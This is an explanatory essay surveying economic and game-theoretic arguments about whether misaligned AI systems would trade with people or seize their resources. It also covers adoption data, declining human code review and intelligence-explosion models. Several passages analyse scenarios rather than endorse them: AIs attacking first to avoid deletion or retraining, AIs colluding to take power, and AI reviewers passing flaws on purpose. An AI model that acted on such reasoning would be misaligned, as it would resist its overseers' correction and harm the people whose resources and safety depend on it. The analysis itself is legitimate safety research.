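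The AI researcher Matthew Barnett makes a similar argument for a world in which AI improves gradually. As long as no single agent holds nearly all the power, even a strong AI has to deal with many others, including other AIs. An attempt to take over the world might fail, and would be expensive even if it succeeded, so the AI would usually do better to compromise. It could become far richer than any human just by selling its work. Barnett thinks people's weakness would give them some protection, in the same way that Jeff Bezos has no reason to rob a minimum-wage worker to protect his position.

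He also thinks AIs would have their own reasons to protect property. Today's best AI will be obsolete once better ones arrive, and a society that robs people because they are no longer productive might later rob obsolete AIs too. Similar reasoning is part of his explanation for why societies don't confiscate the savings of everyone over 80.

Barnett accepts that his argument would fail if one AI gained nearly all the power, or if AIs tried to take over despite the risks. His critics worry that AIs would obey the law only until they could safely break it together, as in Karnofsky's revolution. If they could take everything and divide it among themselves, they would have little reason to leave humans a share. Barnett doubts that AIs would naturally unite against all humans. An AI that made its living by managing human pension funds, for example, would lose its business if the others robbed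 its clients.

### A game in which peace pays

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) use game theory to work out when such a peace would hold. They consider AIs of "moderate" power, too strong for people to control reliably but not strong enough to win a conflict easily and without risk. Under current law, the company that owns an AI can delete or retrain it at any time. It has good reason to do this to a misaligned system, because an AI that shares 80% of its owner's goals is worth much more than one that shares 40%. The AI can foresee this, so both it and the humans have reason to attack first. An attack here means anything that permanently stops the other side from pursuing its goals, including shutting an AI down.

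Salib and Goldstein give the outcomes illustrative values:

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AIs leave humans alone** | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. An attacker gets 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other side is peaceful, and 1,000 instead of nothing if the other side attacks. So both sides attack and get 1,000 each, though each would get 3,000 if both stayed peaceful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

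A contract not to attack would not help, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein instead propose giving AIs the right to make ordinary contracts, own property and sue for damage, as companies can. An AI could then, for example, design a vaccine in exchange for computing time to use as it liked, and a court could enforce the deal. In their model, each trade is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 trades each side has gained 5,001, more than it could have gained by a successful attack.

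The calculation treats a distant gain as worth as much as an immediate one. If each trade is instead worth only a fraction δ as much as the one before it, because it comes later, even an endless series of trades is worth only 3 / (1 − δ). This exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. Below that threshold no number of trades is enough, whereas Salib and Goldstein say that discounting would generally just mean more trades were needed. With one trade a day, the AI would prefer to trade only if it valued a gain a year from now at 80% or more of the same gain today. With thousands of trades a day, even a very impatient AI would prefer to trade. The result therefore depends partly on how much a typical year's trade is worth compared with what an attacker could seize. The model also keeps the value of a successful attack at 5,000, although trade would make both sides richer and so leave more to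 steal.

Even if peace is better for both sides, it lasts only if both expect it to. If the humans are about to attack, the AIs do better by attacking too, since they would get 1,000 instead of nothing. Salib and Goldstein think giving AIs rights in advance would help, because it would show that humans intended to trade.

They think a right not to be deleted would be much less reliable by itself, because whatever it gives the AIs, it takes from the humans. The AIs need more than 1,000 to prefer obeying to fighting, and the humans need to keep more than 3,000 to prefer exploiting the AIs to leaving them alone. Both conditions can be met if a one-sided victory is worth 5,000, but not if it is worth 3,999.

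Salib and Goldstein also cite evidence that trade promotes peace among humans. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a long history of trading with each other have less religious conflict. In an experiment, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. In one review, about twice as many studies linked trade to peace as linked it to conflict. But in these cases both sides were human, so neither could expect the other's work to become worthless. Salib and Goldstein accept that rights would no longer protect people if human labour lost its value, since the AIs would then gain more from seizing human resources than from trading. AIs could have a reason to attack even earlier, because the result requires trade to have no foreseeable end. An AI that expected human work to be worthless in ten years, for example, would have a reason to attack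 before then.

Rights might also help a moderately powerful AI become so powerful that it no longer needed peace. To prevent this, Salib and Goldstein would not give AIs a right to improve themselves, copy themselves freely or keep secrets, and would attach legal duties to the rights they did have. An AI with property would at least have something to lose if it broke the law. Salib and Goldstein conclude that rights, where they make any difference, are more likely to reduce the danger than to increase it, because in their model a moderately powerful AI without rights almost certainly attacks. Someone who thinks companies could keep most such AIs under control would disagree, since rights would make those AIs richer without preventing a war.

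A peace could also be very unequal. In another of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each side would get 40% from a war on average, so it should accept any peace that gives it more. If the war still destroyed 20% but the AIs had a 95% chance of winning, they would expect 76% from it, so people could keep at most 24% in peace. If the AIs had a 99% chance and the war would destroy only 1% of resources, people could keep at most about 2%.

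### An AI that gives human welfare no weight

The economist Henry Thompson, in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (2025), considers much stronger AIs that have no concern for people. His example is an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. It needs zinc, which humans own, and can either buy or steal it. Thompson analyses four situations, and in most of them people have less power than in the one before.

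In the first, people can punish theft, such as by fining the AI or cutting off its electricity. The AI gains most from unpunished theft, less from buying the zinc, and least from punished theft. People will punish theft only if that costs them less than letting it go. Suppose the stolen zinc is worth $10 million. If cutting off the AI's electricity would cost people $3 million, they would do it, and the AI, expecting this, buys the zinc. If cutting it off would cause a blackout costing $50 million, they wouldn't do it, so the AI steals the zinc. An AI that made itself indispensable would therefore have much less to fear from the law, as with the AI-run food companies, which a government could halt only by causing a famine.

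Thompson then supposes that nobody can punish the AI, but that there are several equally strong AIs, each controlling an area. If one takes everything, people move part of their production to another. The AI can avoid this by taking only some of their zinc, which Thompson calls skimming. Let S be what it gains in the first year by taking everything, s what it gains in each later year after people have left, and T what it gains each year by skimming. If next year's gains are worth δ times this year's, skimming is at least as good as taking everything when

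δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

For example, if S is 10, T is 6 and s is 2, the AI will skim as long as δ is at least 0.5, meaning it values next year's zinc at least half as much as this year's. People in this situation get nothing for what they lose. They also depend on other AIs being less greedy. Thompson suggests that a rival might need less zinc or be more benevolent, but if all the AIs wanted zinc equally or agreed not to compete, leaving would not help.

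In the third situation, a single AI rules everyone and nobody can leave. Thompson draws on the economist Mancur Olson's theory that a secure autocrat has an interest in his subjects' prosperity. People who lose everything have little reason to keep producing, so the AI gains more in the long run by taxing them than by taking all they have. The condition is the same as before, except that s is now low because people produce less, not because they have left. Even an AI that enslaved people would feed them and give them medical care if that increased what they produced. Thompson expects AIs to be patient because they have no natural lifespan. But an AI that feared being shut down or overtaken by a rival next month might be very impatient, however long it could live.

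Finally, Thompson supposes that the AI has only one chance to take from people, so it gains nothing from their future prosperity. If people build up a stock of zinc, the AI will steal it. They can respond by producing only what they need themselves, which leaves the AI almost nothing to steal. It can then either ignore them or pay them in advance for more zinc. If the zinc is worth 4 to the AI after subtracting the payment, and ignoring people is worth 3, it will pay in advance if it values a later gain at least 75% as much as an immediate one. Thompson adapts this from a study of traders and bandits in precolonial west central Africa. He describes this situation as the bleakest for people, but in his model they do better when the AI pays in advance than when a patient autocrat taxes them and gives them nothing in return.

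| Situation | What restrains the AI | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| People can punish theft | Punishment costs people less than the theft does | It steals |
| Rival AIs | It is patient, so it skims to stop people from leaving | It takes everything, and people move some production |
| One AI rules | It is patient, so it taxes people to keep them productive | It takes everything, and people produce little |
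| One chance to steal | There is little to steal, so it pays in advance if patient enough | It ignores people, who live at subsistence |

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires three conditions at once: people cannot credibly punish the AI, they have nowhere else to go, and the AI is short-sighted. He adds that if an AI needed nothing from people but harmed them by accident, such as through pollution, they could pay it to stop, but only with what they had, which might be much less than the pollution was worth to the AI.

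The three conditions also assume that the AI needs people to produce the zinc. Suppose the AI that rules everyone could gain 10 by taking everything, as before, and immediately spend 14 on machines that would mine 8 a year without people, starting the next year. It would lose 4 in the first year, but then gain 8 a year instead of the 6 it could get in tax. With these numbers, an AI with a δ below 0.5 would rob people, one between 0.5 and about 0.83 would tax them, and a more patient one would replace them. Patience protects people in Thompson's model, but here enough of it would lead the AI to get rid of them. Thompson answers that the AI would have better uses for its computing power than mining zinc, so it would leave that to people.

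### What people could earn

Thompson relies on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Salib and Goldstein give the example of Alice, a tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, would take an hour and charge $300. Alice gains by hiring Betty because half an hour of her own time is worth $500.

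A person's work is limited by the hours in a day, but an AI can run more copies of itself until it runs out of computing hardware. Following the economist Noah Smith, Salib and Goldstein argue that AIs might therefore hire people for some tasks and save their computing power for more valuable work.

How much they would pay depends on the price of computing. Suppose an AI can make 100 units of some product in an hour, using computing power that costs $1, and a person can make 10. Each unit costs the AI one cent, so nobody who could use the AI would pay the person more than 10 cents an hour. If computing became so scarce that the same hour cost $1,000, each unit would cost $10, and the person could earn up to $100 an hour. The AI is ten times as productive as the person in both cases. In general,

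highest possible wage = (human output per hour ÷ AI output per hour) × price of an hour's computing

The actual wage could be much lower. Buyers might not want the product at $10 a unit, or so many people might be looking for work that they undercut each other. Human workers also make mistakes that someone has to find and correct.

A price of $1,000 an hour would not last if companies could easily make more hardware. If the machine cost $50,000 to build, it would pay for itself in 50 hours, so companies would keep building more. The price would fall until it barely covered the cost of building and powering the machines. If the price halved every year, the highest possible wage would drop from $100 to about 10 cents in ten years. Wages could stay high only if demand for computing kept up with supply, or if something held supply back, such as a shortage of chip factories or a legal limit on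 new data centres.

Recent prices give some support to both sides. AI chips became more expensive to rent in 2026, but Epoch AI found that the price of AI performance fell 13-fold per year. The price of performance matters more for wages because people compete with the AI's output, not the chip. At that rate, the highest possible wage would fall from $100 to $7.70 after one year, 59 cents after two and less than 5 cents after three. The price is unlikely to fall so fast for so long, and it affects only work that AI can already do.

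Salib and Goldstein suggest that more capable AIs would generally gain more from trading with people, because their computing power would have more valuable uses. This is only partly true, because the effect depends on which work AIs get better at. If they got better at designing drugs, computing would become more valuable, and the most they would pay a person for other work would rise. It would fall if they got better at the work that person does. If AIs became twice as good at everything, it would stay the same, since an hour of computing would be worth twice as much but would also replace twice as much human work.

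People might also remain better than AI at some jobs for a long time. Salib and Goldstein mention delicate manual work and jobs with little training data, and speculate that AIs trained on human writing might prefer people for certain tasks. As automated goods became cheaper, a larger share of spending might go to goods and services that still needed human labor, just as farming's share of the economy shrank when it became more efficient. But Salib and Goldstein think AIs will probably do every valuable task more efficiently than people eventually, so these jobs may only delay the problem.

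### Whether trade beats taking the land

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, among others, object that although comparative advantage shows that both sides can gain from trade, it doesn't show that people would earn enough to live on. Horses could still pull ploughs after farmers bought tractors, but their work was no longer worth the cost of feeding them. Comparative advantage also doesn't show that an AI would gain more by trading with people than by taking their land.

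The principle assumes that each side keeps what it has. Villagers with their own fields cannot lose by being offered a trade, because they can refuse it and go on feeding themselves. But they lose that option if someone takes their fields, and a worker who rents her home and buys her food does not have it to begin with.

Whether an AI would want the fields depends on whether it is short of power or chips. Suppose a field of 2,000 square metres feeds one farmer, who works 2,000 hours a year and makes 20,000 units of the same product as before. Solar panels covering the field might generate 80 kilowatts on average. If each AI needed one kilowatt, the panels could run 80 AIs, which could work around the clock and make about 70 million units a year. An AI with spare chips but too little power would therefore lose a lot of output by leaving the field to the farmer. If it had plenty of power but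 too few chips, it would have little use for the field, and might prefer to keep the farmer fed and pay her to work.

Salib and Goldstein also distinguish between a shortage of energy, which people need to live, and a shortage of AI chips, which they do not. They accept that an AI short of energy would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let people starve. They hope that a powerful AI would overcome an energy shortage, perhaps by developing fusion reactors, and then be limited by chips again. But it would also have a strong reason to make more chips. If it kept increasing the supply of whatever was scarce, it might eventually run short of land and raw materials, which people also need.

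Taking the land by force would still be risky, because people might fight back and could destroy power stations and factories if they were about to lose. Salib and Goldstein think an AI would have to be extremely powerful to ignore these risks. Yudkowsky and Soares expect superhuman AI to be that powerful. Much of their disagreement with Salib and Goldstein is therefore about how long AIs would stay at the moderate level of power where war is risky for them.

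### Living off property

If AIs obeyed the law, they would have to rent or buy the field. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, the electricity from its panels would be worth about $70,000 a year. Even if the panels and their upkeep cost nine tenths of that, the landowner would keep $7,000. A worker paid 10 cents an hour would earn $200 a year, far too little to rent the land needed to grow her food. The change that made her work almost worthless would make the landowner better off, so whether people could live well would depend largely on what they owned.

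People own almost everything today, so as a group they would begin with a large income from property. Suppose investments in an automated economy earn 20% a year, and a household with $50,000 spends half of what it earns, or $5,000 in the first year. After 20 years, its wealth would have grown almost sevenfold. An AI that started with the same amount and reinvested everything would have 38 times its starting wealth. The household would own a much smaller share of the world's wealth but would be far richer than before. This is roughly the retirement that Hanson has in mind.

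People disagree about whether that would be a good outcome. Some of Barnett's critics care mostly about what happens to the resources of the wider universe, and think it would be nearly as bad for AIs to acquire most of them lawfully as to seize them. Barnett replies that if everyone were many times richer than today, it would be misleading to call that future a catastrophe because people held a small share of the wealth.

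Many people own very little, however, and would depend on income from the state, or on shares that governments had bought for them before automation made shares expensive. Barnett points out that societies already use pensions to support people who no longer work. But today's pensioners can vote, and most of the people who fund their pensions expect to be old one day. AIs would have less reason to support humans in general unless the law required it.

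Property income also depends on the AIs continuing to respect human property after they become much stronger than people. Human history offers some support for Barnett's view that robbing one group harms everyone. A historian whom Salib and Goldstein quote describes how the Portuguese Inquisition seized the wealth of merchants it suspected of secretly practising Judaism. Foreigners who had lent these merchants money could not get it back, and became reluctant to trade with Portugal. But the Inquisition continued. A society can also protect some people's property and not others'. European settlers in North America enforced property rights among themselves while taking land from Native Americans.

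Barnett's point about obsolescence is weaker for AIs whose successors would share their goals. A person fears losing her savings in old age because she wants to spend them herself. An AI that only wanted more paperclips could hand everything it owned to a better paperclip maker, and would not need a law to protect it once it was obsolete. AIs whose successors would have different goals would have a reason to keep a law that protected the weak, and they would gain less by excluding humans from it as humanity's share shrank.

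Even if the law protected property perfectly, people could still sell theirs. Salib and Goldstein point out that trade in resources lasts only until the resources belong to whoever values them most, and after that people have only their labour to offer. A landowner who leased her field to an AI would have an income as long as the AI needed the power. If she sold the field and spent the money, she would have to live on her wage of 10 cents an hour.

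## The view that human institutions would keep pace

Some computer scientists and economists expect a long delay between when AI can do most work and when it does, because companies have to reorganise before they get much out of a new technology, and laws, professions and habits have to change too. The views described so far mostly assume a short delay. On the slower view, AI would transform the economy over decades, so people would have time to adjust and could use AI themselves against any system that competed with them.

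### Invention, application and adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the best-known version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call AI "normal" because they think it resembles electricity or the internet, which changed a great deal, but gradually and under human direction. They distinguish invention (new methods, such as large language models), innovation (products built on those methods) and adoption (people and firms choosing to use the products). Each happens on its own timescale, so faster invention does little to speed up adoption.

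They divide adoption further into early use and the slower adaptation of organisations, laws and working habits. Narayanan applied this to software in a 2026 conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?* Models are quickly becoming more capable, coding agents have turned that capability into a product, and programmers have learned to use the agents more carefully than they did at first. But he thinks adaptation has hardly started, and he expects it to take decades. It might lead companies to write their own software instead of buying it, which would change what a software company is for.

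His historical example is the factory. Steam-powered factories had one big engine that drove every machine through belts and gears. Owners first replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and gained little. The large gains came from giving each machine its own motor and rearranging the building around the flow of work, which also required new ways to train and hire people. These changes took about 40 years.

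In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a follow-up from September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that people confuse access to AI with use of it. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day. In surveys by the American Medical Association, the share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. Some delays are also ones that no single user can control. Air traffic control still relies on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although everyone involved can see the harm the delay causes.

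### What changed in 2026

The original argument hardly depended on how fast AI improved. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in the 2025 guide that even self-improving AI would not become superintelligent, because better technical design cannot remove obstacles outside the system. They conceded in a footnote that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if AI did improve itself.

By July 2026 this concession had become part of the main claim. Narayanan told his audience that the framework was correct "unless and until" there was some discontinuity, such as one caused by self-improving AI. He still thought no laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a new research organisation in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. The organisation will, among other things, measure progress towards self-improvement. They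 still expect human and organisational change to set the pace, but add that institutions need serious reform to keep serving their purpose.

This narrows their disagreement with Karnofsky, whose argument starts with AI that can do everything a remote worker can and then improves itself. They doubt that such AI is close, and they doubt that it would avoid external obstacles if it arrived. The second doubt matters more for a competition with humanity, because it would still apply if they were wrong about the first.

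### Acemoglu's estimate

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, by at most 0.66% over ten years. Allowing for extra investment, he estimated that output would rise by about 1%.

He uses a standard result in economics. For small changes, the gain in productivity equals the share of the economy's tasks that a technology affects, multiplied by the average saving on those tasks. He takes four inputs from earlier studies:

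- AI could help with about 20% of tasks, weighted by their economic value.
- Firms could profitably use it for 23% of these within ten years, which leaves 4.6% of all tasks.
- It saves about 27% of the labour cost of a task.
- Labour makes up a little over half of the total cost, so the total saving is about 14.4%.

Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives 0.66%. Acemoglu then lowers the figure to about 0.53%, because the early studies measured tasks that are easy to learn and have clear right answers.

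Critics object that Acemoglu's estimate assumes AI's abilities will barely change for a decade. The 23% comes from a study of computer vision, and the 27% is an average from two experiments, on writing and customer support, with tools now several generations old. If AI could help with half of all tasks, firms used it for 80% of those, and it saved half the labour cost, the same calculation would give about 10%. The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used Acemoglu's method with other published inputs and got a median gain of about 0.7 percentage points a year, roughly ten times his figure.

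Even the higher numbers describe a modest change, partly because the method is accurate only for small effects and leaves out the possibility that AI does research or that firms reinvest the gains in more AI workers. Davidson's argument depends on that feedback loop. So the estimate is a reasonable guide to what the tools of 2023 might have done if they had never improved, but a poor guide to the effects of AI that could do whole jobs. It also measures total output, so it would not show whether a competitor was gaining a large share of the economy, which could happen even if the economy was barely growing.

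### How many firms use AI

Surveys of companies show steady but fairly shallow adoption of AI. The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of businesses whether they have recently used AI. In *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026), the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reports that the share saying yes rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. At that rate, it would pass half in a little under five years. A firm counts as a user however little it uses AI, so reaching half would not mean that AI did half the work. Earlier Census figures were much lower, but the question was also narrower, so joining the two series would exaggerate the growth.

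Large companies are moving faster. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. However, the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this, since firms start using AI before they reorganise to profit from it, but it could also mean that the agents are not very useful. The surveys rely on what managers say, which is not enough to determine which explanation is right.

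### Where the gains go inside a firm

Software provides better evidence, because programmers adopted AI early and their tools record every step. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They matched each developer who started using an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. Developers who used all generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, wrote about 17 times as many lines of code and recorded 180% more changes. But they worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases.

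Demirer and colleagues explain the difference by the human work that remains, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort is 0.25. At zero, neither could make up for a shortage of the other at all. A simple version of their model shows what 0.25 means for one stage of production:

Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

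Here X is the code entering the stage, H is the human effort spent on it, and Y is the output. All three start at 1. The exponent is −3 because the elasticity is 0.25, and (0.25 − 1) / 0.25 = −3. The equal weights are only for illustration. If X doubles and H stays the same, Y rises by 21%. If X becomes infinite, Y rises by 26%.

More of the gain was lost after release. More new apps appeared in most of the four app marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them. The extra apps may have been poor, or people may have been slow to find them. The study does not cover software that companies write for their own use, where AI might have helped more.

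These two obstacles would affect an AI competitor differently. A company that employed no people would not have to wait for a human reviewer. But if it sold apps to the public, it would have the same trouble finding users as everyone else.

### A company that doubled its output

A single company can change much faster than the factory example suggests. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double engineers' output within a year. The officer measured output in pull requests, which are sets of changes that developers submit for others to check before adding them to the product. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

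Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, the tenth month after the announcement. The announcement alone had little effect. Output rose by about 12% when a developer first used AI and kept rising with further use. The pull requests also became larger, so developers were not just splitting their work into smaller pieces.

Some of the increase may not have been due to AI. He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. Two stricter methods gave increases of only 14% and 18%, neither significant at the 5% level, though He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows with use. The company was also an unusually favourable case because it did not limit spending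 on AI tools. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in code projects started since 2022, but the estimate for older projects was 12% and statistically uncertain.

The company kept up partly by having people check less. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The company did not have to undo changes more often than before, so there is no sign of a sudden fall in quality, but this measure would not reveal faults that take years to cause problems.

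Human review has also declined elsewhere, though less clearly. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public AI research code from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no trace of AI, and the rate was typically 8 percentage points lower for changes that did. This gap disappears after weighting by contributor, so a few very active people may account for it. But the review rate for contributors classed as "fleet operators" (presumably people running many agents at once) fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

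### People with AI of their own

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that AI should be compared with people who use AI, not with people working unaided. In the guide, they say that human intelligence is special because of people's mastery of tools, not their biology, and that AI is one of those tools. A better AI can therefore improve "both sides of the human-AI comparison". A misaligned system would compete with people who have other AI systems, so it could become much more capable without gaining on them.

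They predict, for example, that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained teams at forecasting political events. The outcome of an election depends partly on chance, and simple software can help people get close to the best possible forecast. Chess is different because calculating further ahead always helps, so machines win. They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. But Hackenburg and colleagues found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026) that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Giving to charity is not quite acting against one's interests, but it is close enough that the prediction now looks less likely to hold.

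How well human institutions keep pace with a misaligned AI depends on how much of the work people insist on doing themselves. Two consultancies, for example, might use equally good AI that drafts a report in ten minutes. A misaligned system runs the first without any staff and produces 48 reports in eight hours. In the second, one person spends half an hour checking each report, so it produces 16. If both systems become twice as fast, the first produces 96 and the second still produces 16. The second could keep up by checking only one report in six, or by having another AI do the checking. It might not need to keep up if customers would pay more for reports that a person had checked.

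The software company in He and colleagues' study chose to have AI do more of the checking. That works as long as the checker is trustworthy. Suppose three AI reviewers each miss 10% of deliberately hidden flaws. If their mistakes are independent, only one flaw in a thousand will get past all three. If they are copies of the same model with the same blind spot, they may all miss the same 10%, and a fourth copy would not help. Using different models helps only partly if they share a weakness. If they all overlook the same 5% of flaws, at least 5% will get through however many reviewers there are.

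Shared misalignment would be worse than a shared blind spot, because the reviewers might let a flaw through on purpose. People using such systems could not rely on them for help against another system of the same kind. They might do worse than people with no AI, who would at least know they had to check the work themselves. Misalignment could become shared if most companies built on a few models, or if developers trained new models on the output of old ones. However, two misaligned systems can have different goals. One that seeks only its users' approval and another that seeks more computing power would have no obvious reason to protect each other, and the first might readily expose the second.

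Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people can control AI without first aligning it, which partly answers even the worst case. Kapoor and colleagues describe alignment as only one of several defences. Some of the tools people need are too simple to have goals. A forecasting team with a spreadsheet and good polling data does not have to trust a language model, and neither does a bank that requires two people to approve a large payment. Simple tools protect people in fields where they are nearly as good as the best AI. They would not help much in a field like chip design if the only AI that could check a new design had the same goals as the AI that produced it.

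### Could AI spread faster than electricity did?

One reply is that AI has already spread faster than earlier technologies. About 40% of American adults used generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, whereas personal computers took three years to reach 20%. Narayanan and Kapoor cite this comparison but point out that a PC was expensive and a chatbot is free to try. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan adds that the 40% used it for only 0.5 to 3.5% of all working hours. Those figures are from 2024, before companies used agents widely, so they are a poor guide to how much people use AI now.

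Another reply is that an AI worker might need less reorganisation than an electric motor did. Unlike a motor, a system that could do everything a remote employee does could read manuals, ask for instructions, and use the same email, software and training as the person it replaced. Its employer might not need to change much else. Narayanan is sceptical of such "drop-in" workers because factory owners once hoped for the same from electric motors. His analogy is strong for today's agents, which do some tasks well and fail at others, so someone has to redesign the job around them. It is weaker for AI that could do the whole job, because little would need redesigning.

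New firms might not have to reorganise, because they can build their business around AI from the start. The electric factory's competitors could do the same with the assembly line once they understood it. The much larger gains that He and colleagues found in newer code fit this idea, though newer projects also use more modern programming tools. If change comes mainly through new firms replacing old ones, it could happen faster than any existing company adapts. Human institutions might then keep up only in the sense that new ones took over, and the new ones might employ far fewer people.

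*AI is Not Normal Technology* makes the broader objection that even if AI's effects are gradual at first, AI may not continue to behave like earlier technologies. The AI-run businesses in the earlier example, which double in size every year, would make up only about 7% of the economy after three years. This would look like ordinary, slow adoption, but the businesses would pass half of the economy four years later.

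### An AI sector that trades with itself

The most important reply to this view is that an AI competitor might not need human firms to adopt anything. If AI-run firms mostly bought from each other, as in Critch's production web, a hospital that took ten years to approve a new system would slow its own patients' care but not the growth of those firms. AI developers already come closest to this, because they use their own products to make better ones. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as the 2021–2025 average. This is the company's own figure, and it counts code, which Demirer and colleagues found to be a poor measure of finished products. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) predicts that each leading laboratory's effective workforce will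 grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands within a year or two, almost all of it AI.

Such a sector would still have to buy things such as electricity, chips and land from human-run firms, and it could pay for them only by selling to people or by borrowing. Suppose 30 cents of every dollar AI-run firms spend goes to human-run suppliers, and AI-run firms earn $100 billion a year from human customers. Their total spending can then be about $333 billion a year, because 30% of that is $100 billion. To grow, they have to sell more to people, so slow adoption by hospitals and law firms would still hold them back.

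But if AI-run firms made more of their own supplies and needed to spend only 3 cents of every dollar outside, the same $100 billion would support $3.3 trillion of spending. They could become ten times as large without another human customer. Slow human institutions would therefore give less protection as these firms learned to build their own power stations, chip factories and machines. That would depend on how fast the firms could build them and whether anyone let them own the land.

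## How much faster research could go when AI does it

If AI systems did all the work of building better AI, each improvement would give a developer more or better automated researchers, which could make the next improvement sooner. Research might then move too fast for any institution that still relied on people to keep up. But discoveries usually get harder as a field advances, so progress speeds up only if the research workforce grows fast enough to make up for that.

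### The feedback loop and its condition

If a new algorithm halves the computing power that a model needs, its developer can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips and have them look for the next such algorithm. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) notes that older technologies had feedback loops too, since engineers use better computer chips to design better ones. However, a better chip did not double the number of engineers.

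Economists describe the loop with a simple equation. Let A be the quality of AI software, meaning how much work a developer gets out of a given amount of computing power, and let L be the amount of research labour. Leaving out a constant that only sets the units,

growth rate of A = A^(−b) × L^c

The exponent b measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and c measures how much extra researchers help at any one time. c is usually below 1 because people working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, L is proportional to A, so the growth rate is proportional to A^(c − b). The ratio c/b, called the returns to research effort, or r, is roughly the number of times A doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The growth rate rises with each improvement in A if r is above 1 and falls if r is below 1.

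If c is 0.6 and r is 1.2, then b is 0.5, and each doubling of A raises the growth rate by about 7% (a factor of 2^0.1). With the same c and an r of 0.7, b is about 0.86, and each doubling lowers the growth rate by about 16%. The table shows the cumulative effect if the first doubling takes three months.

| r | Change in the growth rate with each doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | +23% | 14 months |
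| 1.2 | +7% | 22 months |
| 1 | None | 30 months |
| 0.7 | −16% | 76 months |

Ten doublings would make the software about a thousand times better. At an r of 1.2, the equation gives an infinite A after about 45 months, so it must stop being accurate before then. An r below 1 rules out runaway growth, but the improvement can still be very large. At 0.7, progress slows down the whole time, but the software still reaches the thousandfold improvement in a little over six years.

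The times in the table also depend on the starting pace. If the first doubling took a year, they would all be four times as long. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) consider the initial speed-up from automation, the returns to research and how far software is from its physical limits. They give a 60% chance that a software intelligence explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress, at the current rate, into one year.

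### Is r above 1?

When software and research effort both grow steadily, r is the growth rate of software quality divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third every year. The leading laboratories' staff and computing power for experiments have each roughly tripled every year. This gives an r of 1, which is on the boundary.

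Neither the rate of software improvement nor the growth in research effort is known well. One cited estimate is that software improves tenfold a year when every stage of development is included, which would make r about 2.1. But research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold a year, which would lower r, because laboratories have started running large numbers of AI agents on their own research. The laboratories do not publish how much they spend on this.

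Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concludes from the historical evidence that the feedback from AI improving AI software could overcome diminishing returns. Another Forethought piece, *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, gives judgement-based estimates of the chance that acceleration would be sustained. It puts the chance at about 50% for software improvements alone, about 65% for a loop in which AI improves chip technology, and about 80% for one in which AI expands chip production.

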